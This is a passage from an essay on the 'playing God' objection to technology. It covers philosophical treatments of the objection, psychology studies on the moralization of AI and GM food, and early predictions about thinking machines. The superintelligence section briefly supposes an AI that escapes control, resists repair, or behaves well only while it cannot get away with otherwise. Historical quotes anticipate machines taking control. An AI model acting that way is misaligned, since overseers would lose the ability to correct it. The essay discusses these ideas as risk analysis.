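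Mizrahi turns this into three questions about any technology: could it get out of human control, could it have unforeseen consequences, and could people misuse it? The more often the answer is yes, the stronger the argument against using it. The argument is "defeasible", meaning that good premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, and further evidence may overturn it. The answers also help show what needs fixing. If a technology is controllable and predictable but easy to misuse, it needs better laws more than better engineering.

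Beck (2016), in *“Playing God” with Part-Human Chimeras*, draws a similar meaning from the word "play". He suggests that biotechnology gives people godlike powers, which they may treat no more seriously than children at play. Weckert defends a more sober version of the objection, that technology extends human control into unfamiliar situations where people are not competent to make good decisions. His example is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Anyone who could set the Earth's temperature would have to decide what it should be, and nobody has experience making that decision.

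Simons asks how much power, knowledge and goodness would be enough. If the answer is all of it, people would never be permitted to act. If it is less, somebody has to say how much, and the answer will change as people learn more. But we judge competence the same way elsewhere. A learner should not drive a lorry down a mountain road but may be fit to do so in two years. The objection can likewise be right until people become competent, so the complaint that God's domain keeps shrinking does little to weaken it.

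Simons discusses the philosopher Mark Bedau's suggestion that there may be a more permanent limit to what we can know. Living things and ecosystems evolve, and their overall behaviour is hard to predict from their parts, so perhaps nobody will ever know enough to redesign them safely. Simons objects that this assumes an unproven fixed boundary to human knowledge. But a critic can make the objection without that assumption, because we can't predict these systems well at present.

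This reading makes the first line of the argument easy to accept, since nobody thinks people should act as if they were infallible. The dispute is then about the second line, which evidence can help settle.

### Blurred boundaries

Simons proposes another reading, which tries to explain why evidence so often fails to change people's minds. Societies have to draw some lines that the facts alone do not determine. Dying is gradual, for example, but the law must set a time of death because funerals and inheritance depend on it. Rights and duties likewise require a sharp line between persons and other things, although none exists. People protect these lines by treating them as more than human conventions, and religion has usually supplied the authority for this. On Simons's account, a scientist who blurs such a line seems to claim that authority. Biologists who announce that they have created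 artificial life, for instance, blur the line between what is living and what is made.

One objection is that a mere convention is a poor reason to give up a useful technology. Simons answers that we cannot discard all our distinctions at once, because we need some of them to criticise the others. Someone who attacks the line between nature and culture because it harms persons is relying on the line between persons and things. This is true, but he concedes that people can still revise any particular line. His reading therefore shows that people who make the charge of playing God need not be confused, but not that they are right about any given technology.

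Simons expects experience and stories to change people's minds about such lines more than argument does. That fits the public's warm response to the birth of Louise Brown. He advises scientists to describe their work as a continuation of old practices and to avoid names like "Creation 2.0". This would probably work, but it would work equally well for a technology that people ought to reject.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in a 1999 essay also called *Playing God*, had a similar idea about the boundary between chance and choice, which he called "the spine of our morality". At present nobody is to blame if a child is born without a talent for music. If parents could have chosen the talent and didn't, the child might blame them. Dworkin saw no difference in principle between curing a disease with penicillin and curing it with engineered genes, and thought the dread of genetic engineering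 was "a fear of losing our grip on what is wrong". He noted that people had also talked of playing God when nuclear weapons unsettled old convictions about war and when modern deathbed medicine unsettled old convictions about dying.

Dworkin concluded that when a technology unsettles our moral rules, we should take up the challenge. Refusing would be "irresponsible cowardice", and people who play with fire should "accept the consequences". He was right that unsettling our moral rules does not by itself make a technology wrong. But working out new rules takes time, and going slowly for that reason is not cowardice. His advice also assumes that the people who take the risk are the ones who will be harmed, and that enough of them will survive to learn from it.

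### Two objections to the whole argument

Leaving things alone is also a choice. Hartman, in *Climate Engineering and the Playing God Critique* (2017), quotes the ethicist Cynthia Crysdale, who says that the positive side of the warning against playing God is to "let nature take its course". That instruction is not neutral, because if people could engineer mosquitoes that do not carry malaria but chose not to, some children would die who could have lived. Mizrahi considers this case and sets it aside, observing that people normally use "playing God" for things we do rather than things we allow.

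That is a fact about how people use the phrase, and it does not excuse the people who let the children die. Okorie and Ogunsoto are right that declining to intervene also influences what happens, so anyone who favours it should have to defend it. But acting and waiting are not necessarily equally risky. People who wait can usually act later, but an insect that breeds may be impossible to recall once it is released. Waiting also leads to deaths, and whether it is justified depends on how much people can expect to learn in the meantime.

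The other general objection is that the phrase adds nothing. Philip Ball called it "a meaningless, dangerous cliché" in the title of a 2010 article. Weckert argues that if the charge rests entirely on consequences, we can weigh the risks and leave God out of it. His own test, which doesn't mention God, is whether people extend their control beyond their competence.

Mizrahi replies that his argument differs from an argument from consequences in two ways. It compares human beings with the concept of God rather than making a claim about cause and effect, and it concerns what is moral rather than what is prudent given someone's goals. For example, a plane crash survivor on a desert island may have a practical reason to eat the other survivor, but morally ought not to.

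Neither reply is convincing. Whether a technology could escape control is a question about cause and effect. People also draw moral conclusions from consequences all the time, for example that drunk driving is wrong because the driver might kill someone. Beck, who has some sympathy with the argument, complains that those who use it seldom say what harm they expect. Weckert seems right that "playing God" is not a separate reason against a technology.

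The phrase may still be a useful reminder of what risk assessments tend to leave out. An assessor can list only the hazards that somebody has thought of, and the people who commission the list may want a particular answer. Neither an assessment nor Mizrahi's three questions cover whether those people have the right to take the risk on everyone else's behalf. Another of the Americans he quotes said that people have "no right" to bring back extinct animals and play God, and he takes this to mean that doing so would be a bad idea. But good answers to all three questions would not resolve Émile Torres's complaint that AI companies act without people's consent.

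### Putting the questions to superintelligence

Mizrahi tried his questions on weapons that choose their own targets. They apply at least as well to superintelligence.

A machine that plans better than people do could get out of their control, and Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning one. Although nobody can say that such a machine would want to escape, Mizrahi asks only whether it could.

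A superintelligence could also have effects that nobody foresees. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win, because the beginner knows the grandmaster is trying to win. Similarly, people might be able to roughly predict the outcome of a superintelligence's actions if they were sure of its aims, but they currently have no reliable way to be sure.

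People could also misuse a superintelligence, since it would give whoever controlled it an advantage over everyone else. Better control would not prevent this and might make it worse, because an obedient superintelligence would do whatever its owner wanted. Engineers could design it to refuse wicked orders, but it would then be overriding its owner's judgement with its own, and if it judged wrongly, people would have lost control of it. The builders would therefore need good laws as well as good engineering.

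Under Mizrahi's scheme, the objection is strongest when the answer to all three questions is yes. He concludes that people should then not use the technology until they better understand how it could go wrong. This supports a conditional pause rather than the permanent ban that Senator Sanders proposed.

The condition would be hard to meet. Engineers can inspect an autonomous weapon while it is switched off, but they can't learn much about how a superintelligence behaves without running it, and once it is running it may be able to act. They can study weaker systems, but a weak system might behave well only because it could not get away with behaving badly. Paul Ramsey objected that the first IVF child bore a risk so that others could learn whether the method was safe, and here everybody would bear such a risk.

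Further evidence could still defeat the argument. A superintelligence might cure diseases that will otherwise kill millions, so delaying it could lead to many deaths. Builders also say that if they stop, somebody less careful will go ahead. That claim doesn't change the answer to any of the three questions. It could justify a careful builder if rivals had no way to reach an agreement, but every rival can make the same claim, and most will believe that they are the careful one. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible will reject the second line of the argument for a different reason, which is that nobody could ever have a superintelligence to use.

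If people learned to make a safe superintelligence and keep it out of bad hands, Mizrahi's objection would no longer apply, but some of the others might. A machine that talked and reasoned better than any human would still blur the line Simons describes between persons and things. Sandel could still ask whether its makers were willing to accept anything in the world as they found it.

### Why the questions catch too much

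The problem with this result is that much more ordinary technologies get the same three answers. Kirkham mentions that overuse of antibiotics, including their use to make farm animals grow faster, has bred resistant bacteria. Beck points out that when James Watt improved the steam engine in the eighteenth century, he could not have known what it would lead to.

| Question | Antibiotics | Steam engine | Superintelligence |
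|---|---|---|---|
| Could it escape control? | Yes, resistant bacteria spread | Yes, nobody can easily recall the carbon dioxide | Yes, it might outplan the people restraining it |
| Could it have unforeseen effects? | Yes, including harm to useful gut bacteria | Yes, including climate change | Yes, especially if its aims are uncertain |
| Could people misuse it? | Yes, and farmers have | Yes, and navies used it for conquest | Yes, its owner could use it to dominate others |
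| Could people repair a serious mistake? | Mostly, with restraint and new drugs | Slowly and at great expense | Perhaps not, if the system resisted |

The first three rows are Mizrahi's questions and the last is an addition. Without the last row, the three columns look much the same.

One problem with Mizrahi's questions is the word "could", because almost anything could go wrong. Suppose one technology has a one in ten chance of killing a hundred people, and another has a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion of us. The expected number of deaths is ten for the first and eight million for the second. Both technologies could escape control, so they would get the same answers to Mizrahi's questions, although an ordinary risk assessment would distinguish between them.

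Mizrahi also concludes too quickly that people who do something dangerous are pretending to have powers they lack. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation might fail, and keeps blood ready in case it does, is not pretending to be infallible. To show that people are playing God in Mizrahi's sense, a critic must show that their plan would make sense only if they had powers they lack. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics don't need to be infallible, because they can stop using a drug if they were wrong about it. But the builders of a superintelligence would need to get it right the first time if a mistake left nobody able to stop it. Whether they would get a second chance is an engineering question, and they could answer much of the charge by showing that they would.

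## Who thinks a technology plays God, and why?

A philosopher can show that "playing God" is a weak argument without learning who finds it persuasive or why. Psychologists have only recently begun to investigate those questions, and Waytz and Young believed their 2019 studies were the first to do so systematically.

They began by asking 82 Americans how far each of 19 scientific procedures, such as cloning humans or testing a fetus for desirable characteristics, amounted to playing God. Another 82 rated how morally acceptable the same procedures were. Each person rated only one of the two, so nobody could adjust one answer to fit the other. The closer the first group thought a procedure came to playing God, the less acceptable the second group tended to find it. The correlation was −0.50, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none, so the "playing God" ratings account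 for about a quarter of the variation in acceptability. Nineteen procedures is a small sample, and by the usual calculation the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.06 and −0.78.

Another 365 people gave both ratings for four practices. The correlation was −0.45 for genetically modified organisms, −0.43 for childhood vaccination and −0.25 for military drones. It was only −0.17 for technologies that contribute to global warming, perhaps because people have many other reasons to object to them.

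Waytz and Young wrote the seven statements of the *Aversion to Playing God Scale* to find out whether some people dislike playing God more than others do. Respondents rate on a six-point scale how much they agree that, for example, "decisions about life and death are better left to God than to humans". Four of the statements mention God, and the others refer to a higher power, a nonhuman authority or matters beyond human influence.

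People who scored higher on the scale wanted to give less money to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research (a correlation of −0.30 among 304 people). They did not want to cut funding for other agencies such as the patent office, and they wanted to give more than average to the Defense Department and the prisons, so they were not simply against government spending.

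Waytz and Young also tested the scale with real money. They gave 275 people 30 cents each to keep or to divide between a stem cell charity and a charity that tries to reduce gun violence. More than half kept it all. Higher scorers gave less to stem cell research, but the correlation was only −0.13, and whether it was statistically significant depended on including 11 unusually large donations. In another study, 306 people divided 30 cents between two charities that fight vitamin A deficiency, one of which uses genetically modified "golden rice". Waytz and Young told them the rice was the better solution and that Nobel laureates had endorsed it. Higher scorers still tended to favour the other charity, but the correlation was again −0.13, which means the scale accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in donations.

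The scale may also partly measure the disapproval it is meant to explain. One of its statements is that playing God is morally wrong, and someone who already disapproves of stem cell research on moral grounds may agree with it for that reason.

### Why new procedures seem worse

In the next experiment, 494 people read about an established scientific procedure with known risks and a new one described as reducing those risks. They still thought the new procedure involved slightly more playing God (3.36 against 3.09 on a seven-point scale) and was slightly less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26).

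To check whether people simply dislike change, Waytz and Young recruited 903 more. About half read about the two procedures, which involved manipulating cells in the human body, and the rest read about an established way and a new way of sentencing drug offenders.

| Practice | Playing God: established | Playing God: new | Acceptability: established | Acceptability: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating cells | 3.51 | 3.77 | 5.21 | 4.98 |
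| Sentencing drug offenders | 2.66 | 2.64 | 4.70 | 4.96 |

In the sentencing case people preferred the new practice, so a general dislike of change can't explain the results. Waytz and Young think novelty counts against an act when people believe something other than humans should be in charge, as they may believe about the body but not the courts. A more ordinary explanation is that most people have heard of new treatments that turned out to be harmful, and may not have believed that this one was safer, whereas the established way of sentencing drug offenders has many critics. The researchers did not ask participants whether they believed what they read.

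In the last study, Waytz and Young tried to make playing God seem less strange. They asked 890 people to write about a time when they had played God, a time when someone they knew had, or a time when they had made a meal. Everyone then rated the 19 procedures from the first study. Average acceptability was 4.06 for people who wrote about themselves, 4.04 for those who wrote about someone else, and 3.82 for those who wrote about a meal. The difference between the first two groups and the meal group is small, about a fifth of the usual spread between people.

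Some of the examples had nothing to do with science. One person remembered catching bugs in the garden as a child and killing some but not others. Another mentioned giving birth, and another said that running a small business felt a bit like playing God. People who have just recalled such experiences may find it harder to see playing God as outrageous.

This study is the best evidence that ideas about playing God affect moral judgement. In most of the others, people who disliked modified food for another reason might have called it "playing God" to express their dislike, and Waytz and Young accept that this happens. In this study they assigned the writing tasks at random, but they counted only people who said they had thought of an example. That left 217 and 208 people in the two "playing God" groups and 318 in the meal group. People who can easily recall playing God may have been more relaxed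 about it from the start, though Waytz and Young report that the unequal numbers do not explain the result.

All the participants were Americans recruited online. In most of the studies, their average age was around 30 or 35 and men outnumbered women. The results may not hold for older Americans, and Waytz and Young say they do not know whether Hindus, Buddhists or Muslims would answer the same way.

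### Religion and politics

Waytz and Young found only an inconsistent connection between religious belief and aversion to playing God. In two of their studies, religious people were no more averse than anyone else. Where they did find a difference, religious people usually judged more harshly. They suggest that religion can either strengthen or weaken the aversion. Many Jews and Christians think of God as the only creator, but some traditions, such as Lutheranism, teach that people carry out God's will through their own actions.

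Conservatives and liberals did not differ consistently either. Aversion to playing God was still linked to the moral ratings and the science budget after Waytz and Young adjusted for participants' religiosity, belief in God and politics. But the golden rice donation result was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustments. In the stem cell study, politics and aversion to playing God overlapped so much that neither clearly predicted donations once the other was taken into account.

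The findings of two recent papers on religion and AI seem to conflict. *God or the Machine?* (2026) found that the more religious people were, the more negative their attitudes to AI, both in a representative sample of 1,021 Chileans and among 411 religious Americans. Its American study considered two possible reasons, aversion to playing God and the belief that God made humans in his own image. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found in a survey of 695 Americans that the more religious respondents asked chatbots for moral advice more often.

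The main reason, according to Zheng and colleagues, is that religious people are more inclined to seek moral advice in general. Religious people also reported more often consulting 13 other sources unrelated to AI or religion, though some of this could come from a habit of choosing high numbers on surveys. Greater trust in AI as a moral authority played a smaller part. The two papers are compatible because one measured anxiety about AI and whether people see it as a threat, and the other measured whether they use it for advice. A religious person may fear what AI will do to humanity and still ask a chatbot for advice.

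### Which uses of AI people object to

People moralize a preference or a practical question when they come to treat it as a matter of right and wrong. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues looked for this in attitudes to AI. They first measured the moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024, and AI scored slightly above vaccines and genetically modified organisms. Its score rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to a summary reprinted by the blog Marginal Revolution. Headlines are weak evidence of public attitudes because journalists write them, and a headline about a fraudster who used AI may contain moral words without condemning AI.

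The team also surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the use, between 6 and 44 percent opposed it outright. Most of these opponents were consequence-insensitive, meaning that they would object even if the technology were safe and beneficial. Most also said that a little of it was as wrong as a lot, and that it would be wrong even where everyone accepted it. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most opponents were consequence-insensitive for only three of the four uses it studied: art, companions and legal AI.

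People who objected to one use of AI tended to object to the others. A statistical model with a single underlying attitude to AI fitted the answers better than one with a separate attitude to each use. The team takes this as a sign that people start from a general moral feeling about AI rather than weighing each use on its merits.

The team invited participants back 75 or 573 days after the survey to do a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. Participants whose earlier moralization scores were one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average person and someone who moralizes more than five in six people do) used AI 42 percent less. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer because people who avoided AI gave up a benefit. It does not prove that they avoided it out of moral conviction, since someone who thought in 2024 that AI was unreliable might also have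 avoided it a year and a half later.

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked why people accept some uses of AI and reject others. They listed 100 uses, from thanking an AI assistant to letting AI decide criminal sentences, and showed 12 to each of 589 Americans. For each use, participants ticked any of five qualities that applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was.

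The five qualities explained over 90 percent of the variation in average acceptability between the 100 items, while Eriksson and colleagues had predicted at least 50 percent. They tested each item with a formula based on the other 99, so an item's own data did not help predict its acceptability. The result applies only to averages, and individuals are much harder to predict. Participants ticked the qualities themselves, so someone who dislikes AI companions may call them risky for that reason. To check for this, the team compared people who accepted a use with people who rejected it, and made versions of the five measures that gave both groups equal weight.

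Unnaturalness, the quality closest to playing God, matters in these results alongside risk and benefit. People therefore seem to judge AI by the consequences they expect, at least on average. This is compatible with a single general attitude to AI, which helps explain why one person objects to more uses than another. The five qualities help explain why nearly everyone would object more to being sentenced by a chatbot than to thanking one.

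People with more experience with AI also found more of its uses acceptable. Using AI may have reassured them, or they may have tried it because they already approved of it.

### Does "nothing would change my mind" mean what it says?

The claim that opposition to AI is moral depends heavily on answers of this kind, which psychologists had already debated in the case of food. For *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (2016), Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin surveyed Americans and found that 64 percent opposed genetic modification. Of these opponents, 71 percent, or 45 percent of the whole sample, wanted it prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. These absolute opponents were also more easily disgusted, both in general and by the thought of eating modified food. The researchers thought this explained how people could have strong views on the technology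 while knowing very little about it.

The same team later surveyed 1,599 people in three countries. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reports that 93 percent of French opponents and 87 percent of German opponents were consequence-insensitive. An earlier talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019), put the American share at about four in five. In the talk, the answer that counts as absolute opposition is "This should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".

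The psychologist Edward Royzman and colleagues disagreed in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* (2019). They argue that opponents of modified food care about consequences as much as anyone, but think the food is unsafe and doubt that it is much use. Earlier, in *What lies beneath?*, Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) found that absolute opposition to modified food and other new technologies went with a tendency to feel "creeped out" by strange things, which is a kind of fear. Once they separated this tendency from disgust, disgust had no link of its own to opposition. People naturally feel creeped out by something that may or may not be dangerous, so the feeling fits a worry about safety better than disgust does.

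People who refuse to change their minds may not believe what the survey asks them to suppose. Royzman found this in 2015 with a story psychologists often use, about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and with contraception, and suffer no harm. Many of the people who condemned the act but couldn't explain their judgment did not believe that it would be harmless.

Such disbelief can be sensible. Suppose a shopper thinks that official assurances about a new food are right nine times in ten. Eating the food brings one unit of benefit if it is safe and a loss of fifty if it isn't. On average the shopper would gain 0.9 and lose 5, and so should refuse the food even after hearing that it is safe. Being asked in a survey to imagine that the risks are minor is different from being assured that they are, but the two sound a lot alike.

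The question also seems poor at distinguishing between kinds of opponents, since 93 percent of the French opponents chose the absolute answer. Many may have chosen it as the strongest way of saying no. Some of them probably make an exception for medicines, as the countries Berg mentioned do, though nobody has shown that individuals do this.

Scott, Inbar and Rozin have some good replies to the view that moral opposition is really distrust or worry about safety. People who fear a risk should think that more of it is worse, so distrust is a poor explanation when opponents of AI say that a little is as wrong as a lot. According to its title, the 2019 talk also found that opposition to modified food "Responds Specifically to Moral Countering", meaning that arguments against moral worries, such as the worry about playing God, had an effect that arguments about safety did not. That would be odd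 if the real worry were safety. It also means that some people who say nothing would change their minds do change them when an argument addresses their moral worries.

Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people whether developers should build various AI systems, such as an AI lawyer, an AI primary school teacher or an adviser on healthy eating. Participants explained their answers and said when they would take the opposite view. A language model sorted the responses, and the team checked its sorting against a hundred responses sorted by hand. Those who rejected a system were more likely to appeal to a rule, while others weighed costs and benefits. One common rule was that some jobs need a human because they require empathy or human contact. A better AI teacher would not satisfy a parent who wants their child taught by a human, and that parent need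 not be confused or ill-informed.

Both moral conviction and distrust are probably common, but the standard question can't measure how common each is, and it likely overstates the number of true absolutists. Oldemburgo de Mello, Inzlicht and colleagues found that people with moral objections to AI usually defended them in practical terms, and they suspect that these practical reasons hide objections based on feeling. But people whose objections really are practical would also give practical reasons, and they might say "never" because they don't trust the companies.

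Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), a summary of a talk by Inzlicht, says that moralization makes a person ignore evidence and "treat an empirical question as a settled verdict". The studies do not show this. They found that people with stronger moral objections used AI less, but did not test how those people responded to new evidence. Consequence insensitivity is also not always a failure to think. Most people would oppose slavery however profitable it was, and would be right to. Introducing a later essay by Oldemburgo de Mello, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Inzlicht says that she accepts that such a moral stand could be reasonable and asks whether it is reasonable in the case of AI.

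### What people expect of a more intelligent machine

Most of these studies are about existing uses of AI, such as making pictures or giving advice. People's views on these uses may not predict their views on superintelligence. Someone who uses a chatbot every day, for example, may be terrified of it. In the published research, no one has asked a representative sample the questions about playing God or consequence insensitivity with superintelligence as the subject. The answers would be even harder to interpret than they are for food, because people disagree about whether the risks of superintelligence could ever be minor.

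The closest research is *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026), which reports nine studies of 3,895 people. The main studies used British participants. Some participants read about an AI called OmegaAI and others about a man called Tom. In some versions, a breakthrough suddenly made OmegaAI or Tom far more intelligent, and participants rated them before and after it.

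Participants expected the more intelligent machine to be more moral. They thought it would understand right and wrong better, which would be reasonable, but they also expected it to care more about helping people, avoiding harm and being fair. The jump in intelligence raised this expectation by about one standard deviation for OmegaAI and half as much for Tom. Part of the effect may come from the fairness question, which mentioned being unbiased and impartial. People may expect that of a machine without thinking it is kind.

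Many AI safety researchers think this inference is a mistake. According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so we can infer little about its goals from its intelligence. Myers and Everett point out that more capable AI models currently tend to match human moral judgements better, but they attribute this largely to the work companies put into training them. People who have noticed the pattern could be right about today's chatbots but wrong about a more powerful system whose makers put less of that work into training it.

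In some of the studies, participants rated a more intelligent AI as more dangerous, and in others its intelligence made no difference to how dangerous they thought it was. Even so, they often trusted it more. People can consistently see a machine as both well-meaning and dangerous, since a well-meaning machine with great power could still make a terrible mistake.

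## How were predictions of superhuman machines received before 2023?

The British mathematician Alan Turing expected people to resist the idea of thinking machines, and he spent nearly half of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) answering objections. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of getting it right after five minutes. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, quoted in an introduction to the paper, said Turing meant it less as philosophy than as propaganda.

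### What the founders expected

Turing wrote that some people would say thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to humans but not to animals or machines. He accepted no part of this view, but replied in theological terms that an omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant, or to a machine, if he saw fit. People who built such a machine would no more usurp God's power than parents do when they have children. Both would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". This is an early answer to the charge that makers of AI play God, and it shows that belief in God does not by itself rule out thinking machines.

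Turing gave the name "heads in the sand" to another objection, that thinking machines would be dreadful and so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. He thought that few people put it so openly but that most who considered the matter were affected by it, especially intellectuals, because they value the power of thought more than others do. He offered them consolation instead of a refutation. If he was right, some of the scorn for thinking machines came from fear, though the people who felt that fear could also have had good reasons for doubt.

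Turing had a kinder explanation for other doubters. People told him that a machine would never have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream or do anything really new, usually without giving a reason. He suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and could each do only one narrow job. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

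The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that by this standard we could not be sure that other people think either. He imagined an examiner questioning the machine about the words in its sonnet, and doubted that Jefferson would dismiss good answers as an easy trick.

In a 1951 radio talk quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing said that a machine might think more intelligently than we do, and that even if we could keep it subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, we should "feel greatly humbled". In another radio talk that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), he expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought they were mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what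 the machines were saying. But in a passage of the same talk reprinted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he also said that the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

Butler was an English writer who had read Darwin while living in New Zealand. Taylor and Dorin recount that he wrote to a Christchurch newspaper in 1863 about the rapid development of machines. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* quotes his conclusion that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought the machines would probably treat us kindly because they would depend on us, but he ended by calling for a war to the death against them.

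In *Erewhon* (1872) the inhabitants have taken this advice and banned advanced machinery, so the narrator's watch gets him into trouble. Sci Phi Journal describes the book within the novel that explains the ban. The Erewhonians respond with fear rather than scorn because they believe machines will surpass humans. Butler's reviewers were less worried, and some took the chapters on machines for a joke at Darwin's expense, which Butler denied in a later preface.

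The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he wrote that speculation about machines that learn or reproduce met the disapproval once directed at sorcery. He thought that two hundred years earlier, the Inquisition would have punished anyone who claimed to build such a machine.

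Wiener defended curiosity about such machines but objected morally to the motives of certain owners and engineers. He thought the modern equivalent of sorcery was using the power of automation for selfish profit or nuclear war. He especially criticized "gadget worshipers", who want a subordinate that never answers back and hope to leave responsibility for terrible decisions to a device.

Wiener's fear was more technical. He expected learning machines to be as literal as the charm in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. A machine that plays a war game will aim at victory as its programmers have defined it, even if this means exterminating its own side, unless the definition includes that side's survival. The argument doesn't assume that the machine hates anyone. The Harvard Crimson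 called the book "both fascinating and frustrating" and complained that many of its points were too difficult for the general readers it was meant for.

I. J. Good, a statistician who broke codes with Turing during World War II, made the argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He concluded that the first machine to surpass people in every intellectual activity would be the last invention people need ever make. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote this sentence usually omit the condition at its end, that the machine must be docile enough to explain how people can control it.

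Good began his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He expected some readers to find his remarks fanciful, and in the fuller text in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he thought it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction. According to Barrat, Good later changed his mind, and in notes from 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction" because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. Academics mostly ignored the 1965 paper, so hardly anyone scorned or feared it.

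### Forecasts that failed

On 14 November 1957, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh that he had written with Allen Newell. It was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and he made four predictions for the next ten years, compared with the fifty Turing had allowed for his forecast.

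| Simon's forecast for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, open since 1933, in 1996, and AI systems have since proved more important results |
| A computer will write music that critics value | By the 1990s a program could write passable imitations of Bach, but critics disagreed about their worth |
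| Most psychological theories will be computer programs or statements about them | This has not happened |

In Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, a chess player recalls laughing at the first forecast, having read about the program behind it and knowing too much about chess to believe it. David Levy, an international master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. According to Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts in 1984 still could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. Doubters were right that it would not happen within ten years, though some were wrong to say it never would.

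When the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon for a reference, in the emails published as *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon replied that the predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again. That assessment is too generous, because each forecast included a ten-year limit. According to the Conversable Economist blog post *1957* (2020), the world was still some distance from the future Simon and Newell had described.

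In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists who had extracted quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to make gold. His best evidence came from checking the researchers' claims. Simon and Newell's chess program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. A leading researcher had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that the proof was usually credited to Pappus, who wrote in about AD 300. American agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and still did not have a machine that translated well.

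Dreyfus also explained why early successes repeatedly failed to lead to further progress. A reader works out the meaning of an ambiguous word from its context. But the context consists of other ambiguous words, so a program that must settle each word before any other can never start. People avoid this problem because they can tolerate some vagueness while they read. Dreyfus thought a digital computer could not, since it handles only discrete, unambiguous items. He concluded that understanding language would require an entirely different kind of machine, of which the brain was the only known example.

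This was a sound criticism of the programs of the time, which followed rules written by people. Dreyfus also noticed that people learn such skills from examples, as today's neural networks do. But he was wrong about digital computers. A language model avoids the circle by working out the meanings of all the words together. It represents each word as a long list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts each list based on the others, so the list for "bank" changes one way near "river" and another way near "loan". Because the numbers can express degrees of resemblance, a digital computer can deal with vagueness.

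AI researchers answered Dreyfus with scorn of their own. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long rebuttal, excerpted in The Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accusing Dreyfus of "nothing but muddle" on chess and of defaming Simon. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. CASTAC reports that MIT researchers later invited him to play their program and he lost. The loss embarrassed him but did not affect his argument about language. *AI prediction case study 2*, by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, calls Dreyfus's paper "famously combative", and its tone probably made it easier for researchers to ignore what it got right. By 2007 Dreyfus thought he had won, saying of his opponents that "they've given up", according to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki. He had won the argument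 against rule-based AI, but neural networks began their rapid rise about five years later.

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent expert on fluids, to assess research on artificial intelligence. He described his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as a lay person's view after two months of reading and conversation. He approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but not of attempts to connect the two by building general-purpose robots. His main technical reason was the "combinatorial explosion". A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking four moves ahead, counting both sides, therefore means checking about 1.5 million sequences, and looking ten ahead means checking nearly 3,000 trillion.

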